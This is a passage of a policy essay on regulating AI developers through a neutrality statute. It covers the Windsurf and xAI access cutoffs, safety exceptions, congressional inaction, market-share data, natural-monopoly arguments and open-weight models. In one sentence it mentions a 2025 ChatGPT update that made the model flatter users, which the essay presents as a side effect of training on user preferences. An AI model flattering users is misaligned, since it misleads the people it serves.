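If the model statute had been in force, a court would first have asked which customers were similarly situated to Windsurf. The obvious comparison is with other coding agents that bought Claude through the same API. Windsurf differed from them mainly in its likely future owner. Anthropic could have cited a shortage of computing power, but it would have had to ration comparable customers on equal terms, without putting Claude Code first. Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf off, charged it more or limited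 its requests.

They are probably right about Windsurf while it was independent, but a completed sale would have been a harder case. The statute forbids only unreasonable discrimination, and Anthropic could argue that refusing to supply its main rival is reasonable, since the rival might use Claude's answers to improve its own models. The text has no exception for competitors, so a court or agency would have to decide. A mandatory notice period, which neither Vanderbilt bill contains, would have prevented some of the damage with much less interference.

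OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained. By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, including Anthropic's. Two months later, press reports suggested that Anthropic had blocked the AI company xAI from using Claude through Cursor, another coding agent. The statute might cover that case too, because it forbids discrimination "directly or indirectly".

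### Can a developer still refuse on safety grounds?

A rule of equal treatment is easier to reconcile with safety than a duty to serve everyone, such as the one North Dakota enforced against Norman Brass. Under the statute Ramzanali and Rajan propose, a developer could refuse a customer if it had a good reason and applied that reason to similar customers.

The statute also contains exceptions. A provider need not serve companies that a foreign adversary controls, or that the federal government has sanctioned or identified as security or law-enforcement risks. It also need not obstruct compliance with a law or court order. Another exception, for fraud, illegal activity and security incidents, is badly worded, though Congress could fix it with a few words. The clause lists "protect against" such activity among the things that the statute does not require a provider to do. Taken literally, this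 excuses a provider from stopping fraud when it should permit the provider to stop it. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intend the second meaning, since they accept that a provider may refuse terrorists and slow down spammers.

The cloud bill has a bigger gap. In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali explains that neutrality should protect customers seeking "lawful and reasonable use", but the bill's neutrality section omits those words and bans all discrimination among similar users, even when it is reasonable. A provider that cut off a fraudster would have to argue that a fraudster is not similarly situated to an honest customer. It would probably win, but it would risk triple damages.

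Ramzanali and Rajan's exceptions don't clearly cover a lawful use that the developer considers dangerous. Suppose a security firm wants to use a model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks, and the developer refuses because it thinks the risk of misuse is too high. The developer would have to show that its refusal was reasonable. A published policy that it applied to every similar firm would be good evidence. If it refused outside security firms while selling its own security product built on the same model, the safety reason would look like an excuse.

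A developer might also withhold a model from everyone. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. The model statute would not force Anthropic to release them, because a general pause treats outside customers alike.

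Partial access would cause more trouble. If Anthropic put a withheld model into Claude Code or gave it early to Amazon, other customers could complain of discrimination in the versions available to them. It is unclear whether neutrality would apply to Anthropic's own research. The company plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Ramzanali and Rajan want neutrality to cover a provider's "own uses", but a research team isn't obviously a customer.

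Safety work may depend on unequal access, as when a developer lets a few trusted testers try a model first. Congress could allow this with an explicit exception for good-faith safety restrictions. To discourage abuse, it could require the developer to apply the same restriction to its own commercial products.

Government orders raise less of a conflict, because the model statute already allows for compliance with other laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies as well as the power to block models. Narechania and Sitaraman also think the bottlenecks they want to regulate could be used to improve safety. Making cloud or model providers liable for what their customers do could push them to screen those customers, although the cost of screening might keep new providers out.

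### What Congress has done

By December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these duties for cloud providers or AI models. That month, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) wrote in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the United States had never regulated the problems of the technology markets on which AI depends. By contrast, the European Union's Data Act has required cloud providers since September 2025 to help customers switch to a rival.

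Two broader American bills, neither of which became law, would probably have imposed some of the same duties. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021 would have stopped large platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest, and *How to Regulate the Cloud* concludes that it would likely have applied to the three biggest cloud companies. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have banned designated platforms from favouring their own products. Ramzanali and Rajan think it would likely have covered AI models too.

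No bill specifically on AI neutrality seems to have followed. A minor one may exist, since members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The Senate's better-known proposals had other aims. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described plans for a kill switch, a ban on superintelligence and a safety bill, none of which had a timetable for a vote.

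Ramzanali and Rajan think the FTC could try to impose neutrality under its existing power over unfair competition, but they expect it would be sued. The history of net neutrality suggests they are right to prefer a statute. The Federal Communications Commission repeatedly adopted and repealed net neutrality rules, and in 2025 a federal appeals court rejected their legal basis. California's 2018 net neutrality law survived a challenge in another federal appeals court in 2022. A state could try a similar neutrality law for AI models, but the Senate draft that Stan described would override state AI laws.

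## Do AI companies hold a chokepoint as the grain elevators did?

AI companies resemble the grain elevators only in part. A few companies dominate both cloud computing and foundation models, and some of them compete with their own customers. But customers can switch between suppliers or use models that anyone can download, and AI companies publish nothing like the joint price list that Chicago's elevator firms issued each January. Since *Nebbia*, a legislature doesn't have to prove in court that a chokepoint exists, so the comparison mainly helps to judge whether regulation is a good idea.

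### Sellers, detours and prices

Nine firms controlled the Chicago grain elevators. Cloud computing has many more sellers, but three of them take most of the revenue. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives worldwide figures from the analyst firm Synergy Research Group. For AI models, the newest estimates of business spending on APIs come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. Menlo, a venture capital firm, invests in Anthropic, which ranks first in its estimates.

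| Layer | Company | 2025 share | 2026 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure (third quarter) | Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| | Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| | Google | 13% | 16% |
| Model APIs | Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| | OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| | Google | 21% | 9% |

The three cloud companies' combined share was 61 percent in 2026, the same as three years earlier. It had risen to 63 percent in between, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Quarterly spending grew from $68 billion to $168 billion over those three years, which made room for newcomers. SpaceX now has 3 percent of the market, and Anthropic and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave have 2 percent each.

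Menlo found that three companies receive 95 percent of API spending. A survey by another investor, a16z, found a different leader. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, published in January 2026, put OpenAI's share of large companies' model spending at about 56 percent. The Decoder points out that a16z invests in OpenAI. The surveys cover different months and may not count the same spending, so they don't necessarily conflict. The same three companies lead in both, which is a safer conclusion than either ranking.

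An API customer can usually leave its supplier more easily than a Chicago shipper could avoid the elevators, because many applications can send their requests to another company's model. Yet Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) found that only 11 percent of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same provider. The teams that stayed may have been locked in or simply satisfied. Google had lost more than half its share by 2026, which suggests that the lock-in is not very strong. Leaving a cloud provider takes more work, since the customer has to move its data and often rewrite software built around the provider's products.

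Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI is still like choosing another elevator. To bypass the elevators, a customer needs an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters (the weights) so that others can run it on their own or rented machines. No supplier can then cut off access through an API. According to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the coding agent Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from China. Airbnb and DoorDash also use Chinese models.

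The comparison with the elevators is weakest on prices. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) reports that list prices in July 2026 ranged from $4.25 per million output tokens for a Meta model to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and output tokens make up the model's answer.) Models differ in quality, so a wide range doesn't rule out quiet coordination. But price-fixing is not among the abuses that Ramzanali and Rajan describe, which are favouring one's own products, refusing or slowing service, and forcing customers to buy products together.

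Shared investors are a more realistic concern. Microsoft and Nvidia have put billions into OpenAI and have also invested in Anthropic. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic too. Google therefore profits when Anthropic does well, even though the two sell competing models.

AI companies also compete with their customers, whereas Waite's complaint about the elevators was the toll they charged. For example, Menlo Ventures estimates that annual spending on AI developers' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, in a market that is now $34 billion. Companies that make independent coding agents often buy their models from those same developers. Spending on the independent agents nearly tripled, to $10 billion, so the developers have not shut them out, but Anthropic and OpenAI now have much more to gain from doing so.

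A developer can have a similar conflict without owning the competing product. OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers and uses OpenAI's models among others. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that this investment gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Market shares can change quickly, so the argument for regulation is stronger if the technology itself keeps producing concentration. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), Tejas Narechania argued that it does. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) sets out his reasoning and then disputes it.

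Training a model costs a great deal upfront, while answering each query costs comparatively little. The average cost of a query therefore falls as the developer spreads the training cost over more queries. A second developer would have to pay for training again. Narechania adds that a popular product collects more data on what its users want. The developer can use that data to improve the product, which attracts more users, who supply more data.

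Economists define a natural monopoly by comparing the cost of one firm with the cost of two:

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Here C is the cost of production, Q is the total quantity demanded, and Q1 and Q2 are the amounts two firms would produce if they split it. If the inequality holds for every split, one firm can supply the market more cheaply than two.

Goldstein and Salib offer rough figures to show that AI is different: $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it, for revenue of more than $10 billion. A single firm serving everyone would spend $6 billion. Two firms would together spend $7 billion, because each would have to train its own model. On the essay's own figures, then, AI is a natural monopoly in the formal sense, provided that both firms' models cost the same to run and one firm can get enough computing power.

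The two sides disagree about how large the single firm's advantage is and how long it lasts. Goldstein and Salib say that fixed costs matter only in proportion to demand, and in their example a second firm adds just 17 percent to total costs. Revenue of $10 billion could pay for five separate training runs before the industry lost money.

But the revenue might not stay at $10 billion. If two firms sold identical models, each would undercut the other until the price covered only the cost of running them. Revenue would fall to $5 billion, and neither firm would recover its training costs. Goldstein and Salib make the same point about two factories selling identical ping-pong balls. They think AI models differ enough to prevent this, because one may be better at mathematics and another at code, and some customers will pay for both.

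Their example also puts training at no more than a tenth of revenue, which looks low by the standards of 2026. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports Menlo's estimate that companies were spending $102.5 billion a year on developing models while businesses spent $176.8 billion a year on using AI, or 58 cents of development for every dollar of business spending. This ratio overstates what one firm would need, because the development figure includes the duplicated work of every developer and the spending figure leaves out consumers. Even so, fixed costs no longer look small compared with the market.

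### How long does a lead last?

Goldstein and Salib argue more persuasively that a lead doesn't last. Doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power, so a company willing to sell a slightly worse model can spend far less on training. Training methods also keep improving, and the essay cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $125 million to match two years later. Goldstein and Salib ask readers to imagine a nineteenth-century railroad whose competitors could lay track at half the price every eight months.

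Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a much better model trained for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's method. This is a good answer for a company that wants to match last year's model, but one that wants to build next year's best model still has to pay for the research.

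Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data gives the leader much of an advantage. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. The scarce resources are good problems and virtual environments, which engineers can build without many users. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update led ChatGPT to flatter users. They admit that user data might matter again for work that a model must learn in the real world. Coding agents could be an early case, since a developer that runs one may be able to see which suggestions programmers keep.

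Their evidence on prices is weaker than it looks. They write that o3, OpenAI's best public model in January 2025, cost $10 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends), and that the better GPT-5 cost $1.25 in August. But OpenAI released o3 in April and cut its price to $2 in June, so most of the eightfold fall was a price cut on an existing model. That helps their argument in one respect, because a secure monopolist would have had little reason to cut the price of its best product by 80 percent within two months.

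Output prices for OpenAI's top models, however, have risen. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens at its launch, by which time OpenAI was charging $8 for o3. In July 2026 PitchBook listed GPT-5.6 Sol, the more expensive of two GPT-5.6 models, at $30. Even so, the price of any given level of ability may well have kept falling. The increase doesn't prove market power either. PitchBook warns that token prices are a very poor guide to the cost of a finished task, which depends more on how many steps an agent takes and how often it fails.

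Goldstein and Salib would leave AI companies alone even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize, and read it as showing that innovation is greatest when firms face real competition but can still profit from an advance. About four companies compete to build the best model, and cheaper imitators soon catch up, so the essay suggests that the current level of concentration might be close to ideal.

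This is a strong argument against letting an agency set the price and quality of a single approved model, since even experts disagree about which research will succeed. It is weaker against a neutrality rule, which would still let developers choose their own research and set their own prices. Goldstein and Salib also focus mainly on innovation by the companies that build models, while Ramzanali and Rajan focus on the companies that build products on those models. A start-up has less reason to invest in a product if its supplier can cut it off.

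The essay deliberately leaves out cloud computing and chips. Goldstein and Salib concede that both markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models, and they take no position on whether this will last. So most of their case doesn't apply to proposals to regulate the cloud.

### Serial monopoly and the limits of open models

Ramzanali and Rajan accept that the lead may keep changing hands, but they warn that this could create a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has a monopolist's advantages for a few months after releasing a model. They think this could be worse for application developers than an ordinary monopoly, because small head starts grow quickly when technology changes fast. They also suggest that the lead might stop changing hands if models became better than people at improving themselves.

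OpenAI had half of the business API market at the end of 2023, and Anthropic had more than half in 2026, so one dominant seller replaced another. "Monopoly" is too strong a word, though, because the second-largest seller has 31 percent. But Ramzanali and Rajan are right that a few months can matter much more to a start-up than to an economist studying the whole market. Windsurf lost users when Anthropic cut it off, even though it had other models to offer.

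Narechania and Sitaraman call open-source AI "only an imperfect substitute" for other competition, given how the industry is organised. An open model still needs chips and a data centre, so a company that downloads one to avoid depending on OpenAI may end up running it on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. Some open models also come with conditions. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Meta requires heavy users of its Llama models to sign licences, which it could in theory use to discriminate.

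By late 2026 open models had become a real alternative for some work. Between September 2025 and September 2026 their share of American businesses' usage rose from 11 to 19 percent, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. Both trends are possible because open models are much cheaper. Menlo puts the average price per million tokens at $0.13 for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19 percent of usage comes to about 4 percent of spending.

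Businesses therefore use open models more than the low spending share suggests. But they paid more than five times as much per token for the other 81 percent of their usage. Some may have been paying for convenience or security. Many presumably needed a better model than they could download, and for that work they could not use an open model instead.

In late 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best public models, much as Goldstein and Salib had predicted. Most of the popular open-weight models were Chinese, and 89 percent of American businesses' spending on open models went to Chinese ones.

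An imitator can save money through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. To the extent that developers of open models rely on distillation, their low-cost imitation depends on access to the leading companies' models, and those companies could slow it by restricting that access further.

Imitators cannot distil a model without querying it, so a pause on general release, such as Anthropic's, could lengthen a developer's lead even if the pause was meant for safety. If the developer built its own applications on the withheld model, its API customers would have to compete with those applications without being able to buy access to the model.
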